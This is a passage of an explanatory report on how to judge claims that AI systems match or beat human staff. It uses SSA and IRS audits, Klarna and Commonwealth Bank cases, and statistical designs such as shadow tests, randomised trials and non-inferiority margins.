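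Waits also fell on the other measures. Callers on hold waited 19 minutes on average in September, down from 100 in January, and callbacks arrived after 62 minutes, down from 152. People who got through therefore did wait less. But the label "average wait time" was misleading, because the Social Security Administration (2025) announced that it had fallen to 7 minutes, when callers waited much longer than that whether they held or took a callback.

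The public could not easily check this. In July 2025 the agency removed callback waits and most other telephone measures from its website, and Bisignano told lawmakers that it did so to avoid discouraging people from calling. According to a Washington Post report summarised by Common Dreams, a draft of the audit included a "total wait time" of 46 minutes to over two hours, but this figure was cut after the agency reviewed the draft. Readers can still estimate it from the hold and callback times in the published audit.

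The auditors attributed the improvement to a new phone platform and to changes in staffing, so automation does not account for all of it. The number of employees available for the line fell from about 4,700 in October 2024 to just over 4,000 in June. In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to the phones, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. Those employees did no local office work on the days they answered calls. Managers told the auditors they had seen no major problems in the local offices, but the auditors did not check.

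The agency's later figures are even better. The Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July 2026, and *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives 5.6 minutes for the whole fiscal year, with automation handling 40% of calls. The size of the improvement depends partly on the starting figure. For fiscal 2024, the agency used 34 minutes in August and 28 minutes in October, while Bisignano told lawmakers that waits had fallen from 42 minutes, the figure for the worst month.

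The meaning of "resolved" has also broadened. According to the Social Security Administration's *SSA Commissioner Briefs Social Security Advisory Board on Major Customer Service Improvements* (2026), technology allowed 90% of calls to be "resolved via self-service or convenient callbacks". This describes how callers got a response, but a callback may not solve the problem.

### The IRS collection chat audit

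The IRS's collection department, which deals with unpaid tax and missing returns, had a more basic problem because many of its records were wrong. It runs a live chat staffed by employees and an automated chatbot that gives preset answers without using generative AI. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) examined both. The IRS had expanded the chat programme, and made the live chat permanent in June 2025, without assessing whether either service was effective. Officials had linked a fall in phone demand to the automated chatbots, but TIGTA found that the IRS had done no analysis that could support this.

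When an IRS live chat ends, the employee chooses one of three codes. The code for success, "resolved or deflected", covers both taxpayers who got an answer and taxpayers the employee sent to another part of the agency. The success rate could therefore rise only because employees referred more people elsewhere.

TIGTA classed 46% of the 635,684 live chats recorded from February 2023 to December 2024 as resolved and 54% as unresolved. The unresolved chats included 136,838 that taxpayers abandoned before an employee answered. The IRS leaves abandoned chats out of its own analysis. Excluding them from these records raises the resolved share from 46% to 58%. It would also hide a tripling of abandoned chats, from about 34,000 in 2023 to 103,000 in 2024.

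Even these percentages are uncertain. Employees closed some live chats without a code and gave others more than one, leaving 22,628 more codes than chats. One record showed an employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the software allows only three. IRS technicians thought employees might have left finished chats open, which would also distort handling times. The same fault could make an average handling time 10% too long, an error much harder to notice than 603 simultaneous chats.

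TIGTA tested the automated chatbot's answers directly. In March 2025 its auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's menus and found that 29 (14%) had responses that needed improvement, including broken links. They also typed in 53 search terms, and for 44 of these (83%) the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an inadequate answer. At the end of a session the chatbot asked users two questions and thanked them for helping to improve the service, but IRS officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the replies. The IRS agreed to all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and says it has corrected the links and the inadequate answers.

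### Costs that appear elsewhere or later

A desk can improve its own figures by moving work to another team. The SSA continued to do this after the audit. Nextgov's *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the agency was moving these employees to the phones after only hours of training. Romig and O'Connor argue in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage* (2026) that answering the phones faster set back other work. They cite a Washington Post report that local offices had over 12 million unprocessed transactions in December 2025.

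The reassignments can't explain all of that backlog, because the agency also lost about 7,500 employees in a year. The SSA told NPR that it was temporarily assigning only a small percentage of local office staff to the phones. It also reports that its backlog of new disability claims has fallen by 23% since 2024. A fair test of the phone line would have to include all of these queues.

The National Taxpayer Advocate found a similar trade-off at the IRS between answering phones and processing paper. The agency's main measure, level of service, is roughly the share of calls that employees answer. It was about 87% on the main group of phone lines during the 2025 filing season, but 60% over the full year. To reach the higher figure, the IRS moved staff away from paper returns and letters, and it had about 2.6 million unprocessed amended returns that season. People then phone to ask what has happened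 to their paperwork, and each answered call counts as a success, even if one taxpayer calls three times about the same unanswered letter.

The IRS has since replaced this measure, and it planned to introduce another by October 2026 that counts closed paper cases as well as answered calls and chats. Combining them would make it harder to hide a shift of staff from paper to phones. However, the IRS describes the result as the percentage of inquiries "resolved", and answering a call doesn't always resolve the inquiry.

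Work can also move to the customer. The IRS's collection chatbot sometimes gave people a link to a form without explaining how to fill it in. The agency's voicebots can't pass on what a caller has told them, so the caller has to repeat it to an employee. Suppose an AI system cuts staff time per contact from eight minutes to two, but customers spend ten minutes longer on each problem. Staff look four times as efficient, but the total time staff and customers spend has risen by four minutes.

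Other errors come to light only after the measurement ends. If the system wrongly tells a customer that it has cancelled a subscription, the customer may not find out until the next monthly bill, and a seven-day check for repeat contacts will count the problem as solved. The delay can be longer for an insurer, which may learn that a refusal was wrong only when an appeal overturns it. A patient may deteriorate hours after a system judges the case less urgent than it is.

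### When a proxy is good enough

Managers need proxies to run a service. The length of the queue is the right figure for deciding how many employees to put on the phones this afternoon. Automatic counts are cheap, cover every contact and can reveal a fault within minutes. The SSA, for example, used data from its phone platform to target staff training. Outcome measures take longer and have errors of their own. These are good reasons to use proxies in daily management, but a claim that an AI system outperforms the staff needs a proxy that measures both in the same way.

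A manager can test a proxy, such as the seven-day check for repeat contacts, by drawing random samples of the contacts handled by the AI system and by staff, including those that customers abandoned. The manager can then find out what happened to each one by checking accounts, reading transcripts and phoning customers.

| | AI system | Staff | Lead of the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved according to the proxy | 90% | 89% | +1 point |
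| Solved according to the sample | 78% | 86% | −8 points |
| Overstatement by the proxy | 12 points | 3 points | 9 points |

The proxy overstates the system's performance more than the staff's because customers who dislike the system tend to give up instead of returning. If it had overstated both by 12 points, the errors would have cancelled out and the one-point lead would have been correct. For a comparison, the proxy's overall accuracy therefore matters less than the difference between its error for the system and its error for the staff.

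The sample also has to be large enough. With 400 contacts from each side, and assuming the proxy errs only by counting unsolved problems as solved, the nine-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The staff's true lead is then probably between 4 and 12 points. A proxy is reliable enough when this margin is clearly smaller than the lead the manager wants to claim. Claiming a lead of a few points would require several hundred contacts from each side, and reducing the margin to one point would require about 5,200.

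Even a small sample can correct a flattering figure. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration audited 200 recorded calls and estimated that about a million callers to the IRS's major lines did not get good service in the 2025 filing season, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *New Report on Poor IRS Service*. The level of service that season was 87%.

The manager should validate the proxy separately for routine and hard contacts, since its errors may differ between them. The check also goes out of date, because a software update can change why customers give up, and a bonus tied to the proxy gives people a reason to raise it without helping anyone. The manager therefore has to repeat it with a new sample after any such change, and at least every few months.

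In the meantime, an employer can publish each common measure beside another that would expose its main weakness.

| Common measure | What it can hide | Measure to publish beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Customers who gave up | Share of all contacts solved, counting abandoned ones as unsolved |
| Contacts marked "resolved" | Referrals, and customers who stopped responding | Repeat contacts within seven days through any channel |
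| Survey score | People who got no survey or ignored it | Outcomes for a random sample of everyone who made contact, with the response rate |
| Average speed of answer | Callbacks counted as zero, and callers who never got through | Median and longest waits from request to conversation, including callbacks, and the share never answered |
| Number of customers served | Several contacts about one problem | Number of separate problems solved |
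| Average handling time | Work left to the customer or to other teams | Total staff and customer time per solved problem |
| Share of calls answered | Backlogs in the teams that lent their staff | Size and age of the backlog in those teams |
| Repeat contacts within seven days | Harm that appears later, and customers who never return | Outcomes for a random sample after several months, including decisions reversed on appeal |

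## Designing the comparison and setting its margin

Even a good outcome measure gives the wrong result if the AI system handled easier cases than the staff or worked in a quieter month. An employer can compare the two by looking at figures from before and after the change, replaying past cases, running a shadow test or assigning live work at random. Designs later in this list generally cost more, but they rule out more errors.

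### Before-and-after figures

Before-and-after figures are easy to get because the desk has usually recorded them already. For example, a desk might receive 2,000 contacts a week, 1,100 easy and 900 hard. Its staff solve 94% of the easy contacts and 70% of the hard ones. An AI system then takes over 900 easy contacts and 100 hard ones, and solves 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones.

| | Easy contacts solved | Hard contacts solved | All contacts solved |
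|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before | 1,034 of 1,100 (94%) | 630 of 900 (70%) | 1,664 of 2,000 (83.2%) |
| AI system, after | 810 of 900 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |
| Staff, after | 188 of 200 (94%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 748 of 1,000 (74.8%) |
| Whole desk, after | 998 of 1,100 (90.7%) | 610 of 900 (67.8%) | 1,608 of 2,000 (80.4%) |

The manager can truthfully report that the system solves 86% of its contacts, while the staff solve 74.8% now and solved 83.2% before. Yet the staff are better at both kinds of contact, another case of Simpson's paradox. The staff also seem to have got worse since the system arrived, but only because they now spend most of their time on hard contacts. The desk as a whole handled the same mix of contacts in both periods, and it now solves 56 fewer problems a week.

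On the desk's full mix, the system would solve 72% and the staff 83.2%. This correction for case mix depends on how well the labels "easy" and "hard" describe the cases. If the system kept the simplest billing disputes and passed the worst to the staff, its 100 hard contacts were easier than the staff's 800, and it really trails the staff by more than 20 points on hard contacts.

Comparing the whole desk before and after avoids this trap, but other things may also have changed, such as the company simplifying its bills in the same month. Employers may also bring in a new system after a bad spell, and bad spells often end on their own. A second desk without the system offers some protection. If the share of problems solved rises by three percentage points at the desk with the system and by four at the other, the system probably didn't cause the improvement. This assumes that results at the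 two desks would otherwise have changed by similar amounts.

A phased rollout makes that assumption safer, especially if the employer randomly chooses which team gets the system first. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers experienced in experiments on how AI affects people's performance, includes phased rollouts among the solutions it collects.

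### Replay of past cases

In a replay, the employer gives the AI system old cases and compares its decisions with the staff's and with what happened later. A replay can take days rather than months, puts no customer at risk and can cover thousands of cases, so it is a good way to reject a weak system early. It is much less reliable as evidence that a system beats the staff, because the staff's work shaped the records. A chat transcript contains the customer's answers to an employee's questions, so the system receives facts that it might never have asked for. A claims file may include notes that someone added after the decision.

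The most serious problem is selective labels. Suppose an insurer's staff decided 1,000 claims last year. They paid 800, and later audits found that 40 of those were invalid. They refused 200, and nobody knows how many of those were valid. In a replay, the AI system disagrees with the staff on 100 claims. It refuses 40 that the staff paid, 20 valid and 20 invalid, and pays 60 that the staff refused.

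On the 800 claims with known outcomes, the staff and the system each made 40 errors. The staff paid 40 invalid claims, while the system paid 20 invalid claims and refused 20 valid ones. An analyst who scored only these claims would call the result a draw. But if the other 60 claims were all valid, the system made 60 fewer errors than the staff, and if they were all invalid, it made 60 more. Adding more past claims doesn't help, because some of their outcomes will be unknown too. The analyst also can't assume that the 60 resemble the paid claims, 95% of which were valid, because the staff had reasons for refusing the 60 that may not be in the file.

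*AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, recommends a more careful kind of replay called off-policy evaluation. One common version uses only the past cases in which staff made the same decision the system would have made, and gives extra weight to decisions staff rarely made. It can work if staff paid some claims like the disputed 60 and refused others, for reasons the file records, but not if they refused every such claim, because then there are no outcomes to weight.

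### Shadow tests

A shadow test runs the AI system on live cases as they arrive, alongside the staff, but no one acts on its decisions. The test data therefore reflect the real mix of cases, which past data may not capture, as *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* points out. The staff must not see the system's answers, or they may copy them.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a shadow test that caught a failing model. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On past cases that the researchers had held back from training, its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen kidney that needs surgery above one that doesn't, was 0.90. In the shadow test, on 523 kidneys in late 2020, the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance, and the model flagged every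 kidney as needing surgery.

The new patients were younger, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for these differences hardly helped. The main cause was the image format. The researchers had trained the model on JPEG files, but the live images were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to about 0.85, and after retraining, the model scored about 0.91 in a second shadow test. The original replay could not have revealed the fault, because all its images came from the same set of files.

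A shadow test takes more time and money than a replay because the employer has to connect the system to live data, wait for enough cases and pay people to grade the answers. The grading is easy to leave out. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such tests published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against the clinical facts at the site.

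Even a careful shadow test leaves some questions open. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for diagnosing tissue samples, notes that such a test can assess accuracy and reliability on incoming cases but cannot directly show that workload falls. At a help desk, the customer never sees the system's reply, so nobody learns whether they would have understood it, argued with it or given up. Selective labels also remain a problem, because staff still decide which claims the insurer pays.

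### Randomising the advice when a person must decide

Sometimes the law or the stakes prevent an employer from letting a system decide cases by itself. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) propose a design that can still compare people alone, people with AI and AI alone. The system makes a recommendation for every case, but the person deciding sees it in only a randomly chosen half of cases.

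They applied the method to bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. At an arrestee's first hearing, a judge either releases the person without a deposit or requires cash bail. A risk score called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to recommend one or the other. The score is a fixed formula rather than a modern AI model, but the statistical problem is the same.

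The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests and counts two kinds of error: releasing someone whom the police later arrest for a new crime, and demanding bail from someone who would not have been arrested for one if released. The second kind is hard to count because of the selective labels problem: nobody can observe what a person would have done if the judge had not demanded bail. Imai (2025) gave the counts for each group in a talk with the same title.

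| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then arrested again | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Released, not arrested again | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |

Random assignment makes it possible to compare the hidden errors by subtraction, because both groups should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge either releases these people, which the records show, or demands unnecessary bail, which the records can't show. With the score, the share rightly released was 0.7 points higher, so the share facing unnecessary bail must have been 0.7 points lower. This gives the difference between the groups but not the total amount of unnecessary bail.

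Releases followed by a new arrest were 1.1 points less common with the score, so the judge's total error rate was just under two points lower. The margin of error on this simple calculation is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted for the characteristics of each case, found no significant improvement.

The subtraction relies on two conditions besides random assignment. Arrestees must not know whether the judge saw the score, because knowing might change their behaviour. The score in one case must also not influence the judge's decision in the next, so the researchers used only first arrests.

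The score never decided a case alone, so the data give only a range for the difference between its error rate and the judge's. Where the two agree, they are right or wrong together. Where the score recommended bail and the judge released the person, the records show which was right. The uncertainty comes from cases where the score recommended release and the judge demanded bail, which resemble the insurer's 60 claims. These made up 89 of the 943 cases (9.4%) in which the judge did not see the score. Each could be the judge's error or the score's, so the difference in error rates is uncertain by twice that share, or about 19 points. Data from the cases in which the judge saw the score narrow the range to 14 points or less, because the judge released more of the people the score recommended releasing, which revealed more outcomes.

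Even with this uncertainty, the analysis found that replacing the judge with the score would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail. The difference in releases followed by a new arrest was generally not significant. Whether the judge or the score was better overall therefore depends on how bad each error is. The judge was reliably better if one case of unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios the data did not show which was better, and they did not favour the score at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. The paper's summary, that replacing the judge gives worse performance, is somewhat stronger than the overall result when both errors count equally.

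The researchers also tested Llama 3, an older open language model, and found that it too would have demanded more unnecessary bail. They gave it only the facts the score uses, whereas a judge may also have a police affidavit and information from the defence lawyer. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do with the full file. All the results are interim and come from one county and about 40% of the trial's cases.

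The same method can identify cases that are safe to hand over. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for types of case in which following the score would reduce errors even under the worst assumption about every unknown outcome. They found only a few, in which the arrestee had relatively high risk scores and a warning for violence. The benefit was about 0.4 points. An insurer could use this cautious rule to choose which claims, if any, the system should decide first.

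### Random assignment of live work

The strongest design randomly assigns each new case to the AI system or the staff, so both receive about the same mix, including easy and hard cases that nobody has labelled as such. An insurer that lets the system decide a random half of its claims can then use the same subtraction as the bail trial to estimate the difference in errors, without knowing which of the refused claims were valid.

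This design is expensive because the employer has to pay for the system while keeping enough staff to do their half of the work. Some customers also receive the worse service, whichever that turns out to be. Such tests are rare even in medicine. HealthDay (2026) reported that, of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States, researchers could link only 2.5% to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. But random assignment is feasible, as shown by experiments at Alibaba, in debt collection and in job interviews, and by the MASAI trial in breast cancer screening.

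A randomised test can mislead if staff handle some of the system's contacts. Suppose the system passes a third of its contacts to the staff, who solve most of them. The system's results then look good partly because of the staff's work. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) warns of the same effect in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). If patients on the weaker drug take more additional medicine, the two drugs can look equally good. An employer that will keep these staff can include the contacts they solve in the system's results, because customers will continue to get the combined service. An employer that plans to dismiss them should count those contacts as failures.

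Returning customers can also blur the comparison, so the lottery should assign customers rather than contacts. Analysts should count each customer's results for the side that the lottery chose, even if the other side finished the job. The staff may also start using AI on their own. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that people in their control groups could easily get access to AI. If this happens at the desk, the manager is comparing the system with staff who use AI.

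Some comparisons require the employer to assign workers or teams instead of cases. For example, an employee who has learned from an AI drafting tool can't go back to working as if they had never used it. A test that assigns teams must be much larger, because contacts handled by the same team tend to have similar results. If each team handles 500 contacts and the correlation between results within a team is only 0.01, the test needs about six times as many contacts as one that assigns contacts individually (1 + 499 × 0.01).

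### Superiority and non-inferiority

A manager who says the system outperforms the staff is claiming superiority. One who says it works "at least as well" can usually show only non-inferiority, which means that any loss in performance is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Equivalence means that the difference is smaller than the margin in both directions.

The EMA draft defines superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence using a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. Superiority requires the whole interval to favour the new treatment. Non-inferiority requires the interval to exclude a loss as large as the margin, and equivalence requires it to lie between the margins on both sides. Each rule limits the chance of wrongly reaching its conclusion to 2.5%.

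The table shows these rules applied to repeat contacts, with a margin of two percentage points. A negative difference means that fewer of the system's customers had to make contact again.

| Contacts on each side | Staff | AI system | 95% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20% | 23% | −2.7 to +8.7 points | Inconclusive |
| 10,000 | 20% | 20.2% | −0.9 to +1.3 points | Non-inferior |
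| 50,000 | 20% | 21% | +0.5 to +1.5 points | Non-inferior, but worse |
| 10,000 | 20% | 18% | −3.1 to −0.9 points | Superior |

In the first row, the manager could truthfully report "no significant difference" between the system and the staff, but the system might still send back almost nine more customers in every hundred. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result can occur either because the two are equivalent or because the test was too small. If "no significant difference" were enough, an employer could make any system look as good as the staff by testing it on very few cases.

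The third row shows the opposite situation, in which the test is large enough to establish that the system is worse than the staff, but by less than two points. An employer can reasonably call this system good enough, but not better than the staff.

Some AI researchers already use these tests. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares AI agents with top human performers at working out what a piece of software does. It tests whether an agent's average score on a scale of understanding could be more than one point below the humans' average. It accepts a 5% chance of wrongly passing an agent, twice the EMA's limit, so readers need to check the error rate as well as the margin.

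### How many cases the test needs

Suppose 20% of the staff's customers return about the same problem, and the manager wants to rule out an increase of two points. The usual formula for the number of contacts on each side is

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 1.28)² / Δ²

where p is the repeat rate (0.20) and Δ is the margin (0.02). The 1.96 corresponds to a one-sided error of 2.5%. The 1.28 corresponds to 90% power, meaning that a system exactly as good as the staff would have a 90% chance of passing. The result is about 8,400 contacts on each side. A desk that receives 1,000 contacts a day would need 17 days to collect them and another week to count the last repeat contacts.

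The number is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Contacts on each side |
|---|---|
| None | 8,400 |
| 80% power instead of 90% | 6,300 |
| Margin of five points | 1,300 |
| Margin of one point | 33,600 |
| System really one point better than the staff | 3,700 |
| System really one point worse than the staff | 34,200 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases the test needs. A system that is slightly worse than the staff also needs a very large test to show that it is within the margin. If the margin is two points and the system is one point worse, for example, the test has to distinguish a loss of one point from a loss of two.

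A cautious employer may not want to send half its customers to an untested system. If it sends only a tenth, the same precision requires about 4,700 contacts for the system and 42,000 for the staff. Fewer customers deal with the system, but the test takes 47 days instead of 17.

### Who sets the margin and why

The margin is how much worse the service may become, so neither the supplier nor a manager whose bonus depends on the result should set it. The EMA draft recommends consulting experts or patient representatives. For a help desk, the employer could consult experienced employees and customers, including customers who have had serious billing problems. The employer can make the final choice, but it should publish its reasons.

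A good justification describes the margin's practical consequences. At 1,000 contacts a day, a margin of two points means that up to 20 more customers a day have to come back, or about 7,300 a year. People can discuss whether that is acceptable more sensibly than they can discuss a percentage. The usual rate also matters, because adding two points to a 20% repeat rate raises it by a tenth, while adding two points to a 2% error rate doubles it.

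The margin also has to be smaller than the benefit of the existing service. In the EMA draft's example, past trials suggest that an established drug beats a placebo by 10 to 16 points. A margin of 4 preserves at least 60% of that benefit, because 6 points remain even if the true benefit is only 10. With a margin of 10, a drug that does nothing could pass. If the desk's staff raise the share of problems solved by only ten points over no service, a useless system could pass with a ten-point margin too. Even a margin that preserves most of the benefit can be too wide, because losing a small fraction of a large benefit can still be serious.

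One common but weak way to choose a margin is to start from what the test can detect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares methods for making automated decisions, uses a two-point margin and notes that its paired comparisons could not support a smaller one. It advises a smaller margin, however, for users for whom a wrong action is much worse than a review. The EMA draft calls it bad practice to adopt an arbitrary margin because it is achievable. If the test is too small for a defensible margin, the employer should admit that it can't show non-inferiority.

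Researchers can also base the margin on earlier studies. *CrownGen* (2025), a study of AI-assisted dental crown design, allowed a loss of 5% of its rating scale because trials of dental restorations commonly allowed differences of 10 to 15 points. Precedent is a reasonable starting point, and 5% is stricter than those earlier margins, but researchers still have to explain what a loss of that size would mean for patients.

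Cost is the most tempting reason for a wide margin. The alternative annotator test, for example, allows a model to trail people by up to 20 points, partly because the model is cheaper. Under the EMA draft, assumed advantages like this do not justify a wider margin. Regulators can weigh a drug's greater convenience or safety against a small loss of benefit once the trial has demonstrated both. An employer could likewise test quality against a strict margin, measure savings separately, and then openly defend the trade.

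Margins can also add up. If each new version of the system only has to be within two points of the previous one, five updates could lower performance by ten points without any version failing. Comparing every version with the original human baseline prevents this.

Careless testing makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Suppose 20% of the staff's customers and 24% of the system's customers return, but the software detects only half of them. The measured rates are then 10% and 12%, so a four-point gap looks like two points. A true gap of five points also looks like two if 30% of the customers assigned to each side end up being served by the other. These faults would make a superiority test harder for the system to pass. The desk can check whether graders miss bad replies by slipping some deliberately bad ones into their pile.

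Finally, the manager must choose between superiority and non-inferiority before seeing the results. Otherwise, a company that failed to show that its system was better could claim it was "no worse" by choosing a margin just wide enough to pass. The EMA draft says that such a switch is rarely acceptable.

### Rare harms

Average results are a poor guide to rare disasters, such as a chatbot telling a customer to ignore a gas leak. If a test finds no such events in n cases, the true rate is probably below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n and lower when p is higher.

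If a test of 30,000 cases produces no events, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a desk that handles 365,000 contacts a year would have about 36 events. A single event in the test would raise the upper limit to about 1 in 6,300.

Showing that the system is no worse than the staff is harder still, because the staff's rate may be very low. Detecting a doubling of that rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would require about 315,000 contacts each for the system and the staff. Few employers can run a test of that size before the handover, which is one reason to keep monitoring afterwards.

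A stress test can give stronger evidence by focusing on dangerous cases. Suppose 1 contact in 1,000 involves a threat to someone's safety, and the desk writes 500 realistic examples. If the system handles all of them properly, it probably fails on fewer than 0.6% of such contacts, or about 1 in 170,000 of all contacts. This holds only if the examples resemble what real customers write and cover the right dangers. The *practical guide* for orthopaedics requires a similar test before a system affects patients, using images with severe distortion from metal implants and anatomy unlike the training data. Staff should take the same stress test where possible, since they may fail some of it too.

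### Subgroups

A system can pass on average but serve one group badly. Suppose it lowers repeat contacts by half a point for 90% of customers but raises them by 15 points for the 10% who write in a second language. The average increase is about one point, so the system would be judged non-inferior in a large enough test with a margin of two points. Before the test, the manager should therefore list the groups most likely to suffer and set a margin for each.

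Analyzing results by group can multiply the size of the test. To show non-inferiority separately in a group with the same repeat rate, the desk needs about 8,400 contacts from that group on each side. Testing whether the system's effect differs between two groups requires about four times as many contacts as measuring its overall effect. If the groups are equal in size, each estimate uses half the data and so has twice the variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again.

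If the manager checks many groups for problems, some will appear by chance. With ten independent groups and a 5% error rate for each, there is a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Results for groups that nobody named in advance are best treated as reasons for another test.

A model can also look safer than it is when tested on a small group. Kwong and colleagues reported that their repaired kidney model caught 100% of the obstructed kidneys among girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but the test included only six such kidneys. A model that missed 39% of them would still have a 5% chance of catching all six. The 39% comes from the exact calculation behind the rule of three, since the rule itself is too rough for such small numbers.

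### Preregistration and the 2026 guidelines

Preregistration means publishing the plan, with a date, before collecting the data. It prevents the manager from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards, though it doesn't fix a bad test. If a system is no better than the staff and the manager tests five unrelated outcomes for superiority, there is a 12% chance that at least one will favour the system by luck, instead of the intended 2.5%. Stopping as soon as the results look good also makes a false success more likely. Checking the results at five equally spaced points nearly triples the chance of one unless the plan corrects for the repeated checks.

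The help desk's plan could fit on a page. A lottery might assign customers to version 4.1 of the system or to current staff until each group has 8,400. The single main outcome would be a repeat contact through any channel within seven days, with a margin of two points. The plan would also list the subgroups, the harms that would stop the test early, and what the employer will do if the system fails. Without that last item, a manager can keep running tests until the system passes one.

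*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent guidance, with 33 guidelines. They concern experiments in which some people use AI and others do not, so they don't directly cover a system that works alone. Much of the advice still applies to such a system, including choosing one main outcome in advance, stating whether the test is for superiority or non-inferiority, scoring both sides by the same criteria, blinding the graders and reporting harms on each side. Other parts, such as measuring people's experience with the AI and giving everyone an identical interface, apply mainly to studies of people who use AI.

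Kelly and colleagues also recommend a stricter threshold for new claims about the effects of AI, a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. If the help desk reduced its one-sided error rate in proportion, its test would need about 13,400 contacts on each side instead of 8,400. However, they allow a less strict threshold for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people in each group, and the desk's test would qualify. They acknowledge that nobody has yet checked whether following their guidelines improves research.

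They also advise fixing the model version for the whole test. This can be difficult, and several researchers told Paskov and colleagues that models had changed during their studies. If the supplier updates the system halfway through the desk's 17 days, the result averages two systems, one of which no longer exists. The contract should therefore guarantee access to a fixed version until the test ends, and the published result should name that version.

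## Customer service and phone work

Testing whether an AI system outperforms customer service staff should be easy, because software records every chat and call, and companies can assign them at random to the AI or to staff. Few companies have published such a test. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank of Australia relied on simpler figures when they announced that AI had taken over part of their customer service, and both later had to reconsider. The best evidence comes from randomised experiments at Alibaba, a Chinese lender and a recruitment firm.

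### Klarna's figures

In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, gave customers an AI assistant that uses OpenAI's technology. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reprints the results Klarna announced after one month. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats, and Klarna said it was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Its satisfaction score was on par with human agents'. Repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

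These figures cover outcomes as well as volume, which makes the announcement more informative than most. But Klarna did not say which chats the assistant handled, and easier chats could explain the whole fall in repeat inquiries. For example, customers might come back after 10% of easy chats and 30% of hard ones, no matter who handled them. Staff with equal numbers of each would then get repeat inquiries after 20% of their chats, while an assistant whose chats were three-quarters easy would get them after 15%, a rate one-quarter lower. Klarna attributed the fall to greater accuracy, which may be right, but repeat inquiries also fall when more customers give up.

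"On par" is also hard to interpret without knowing the two scores, how many customers replied, and how much lower the AI's score would have had to be for Klarna to call it worse.

Klarna's figure of 700 agents also needs explaining, because 2.3 million chats at 11 minutes each would take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for some 2,600 people. The figure could still be right if agents handled nearly four chats at once, which is plausible for text. Each chat would then have taken only about three minutes of an agent's working time, and customers would have spent most of the 11 minutes waiting. The assistant would have saved customers a lot of time but saved Klarna much less labour per chat than the drop from 11 minutes to two suggests. The other possibility is that the assistant took chats that were always much shorter than average, which would make the time comparison unfair to the staff.

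In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight in organising its customer service, and that this had lowered quality. Klarna does not appear to have published any measurement of the drop, so his admission is no easier to check than the original claim. He still backed the assistant. On an earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, he said it could now do the work of more than 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to CX Dive (2025), but these figures measure volume and cost, not quality.

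By February 2026 Klarna was planning a two-tier service, in which AI handles basic requests and people look after VIP customers. CX Foundation (2026) reports that Klarna was recruiting some of its "most passionate" customers to work part-time from home, and that Siemiatkowski described satisfaction with them as "through the roof". This can't be compared with the assistant's score without exact figures, and even then the comparison would be difficult, because enthusiasts who serve VIP customers have a different job from an assistant that serves everybody else.

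### Commonwealth Bank's phone calls

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which represents bank employees, took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. Union members reported that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank withdrew the job cuts, apologised and admitted that it had not adequately considered everything relevant to the decision.

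Both sides may have been right about the calls. If demand rose by 3,000 calls a week and the bot dealt with 2,000 of them, the staff would still receive 1,000 more than before. The bot would have been useful, but the bank would still have needed all its employees. To decide how many people it needs, a bank has to forecast how many calls will still reach them, which depends on demand as well as on how many calls the bot handles.

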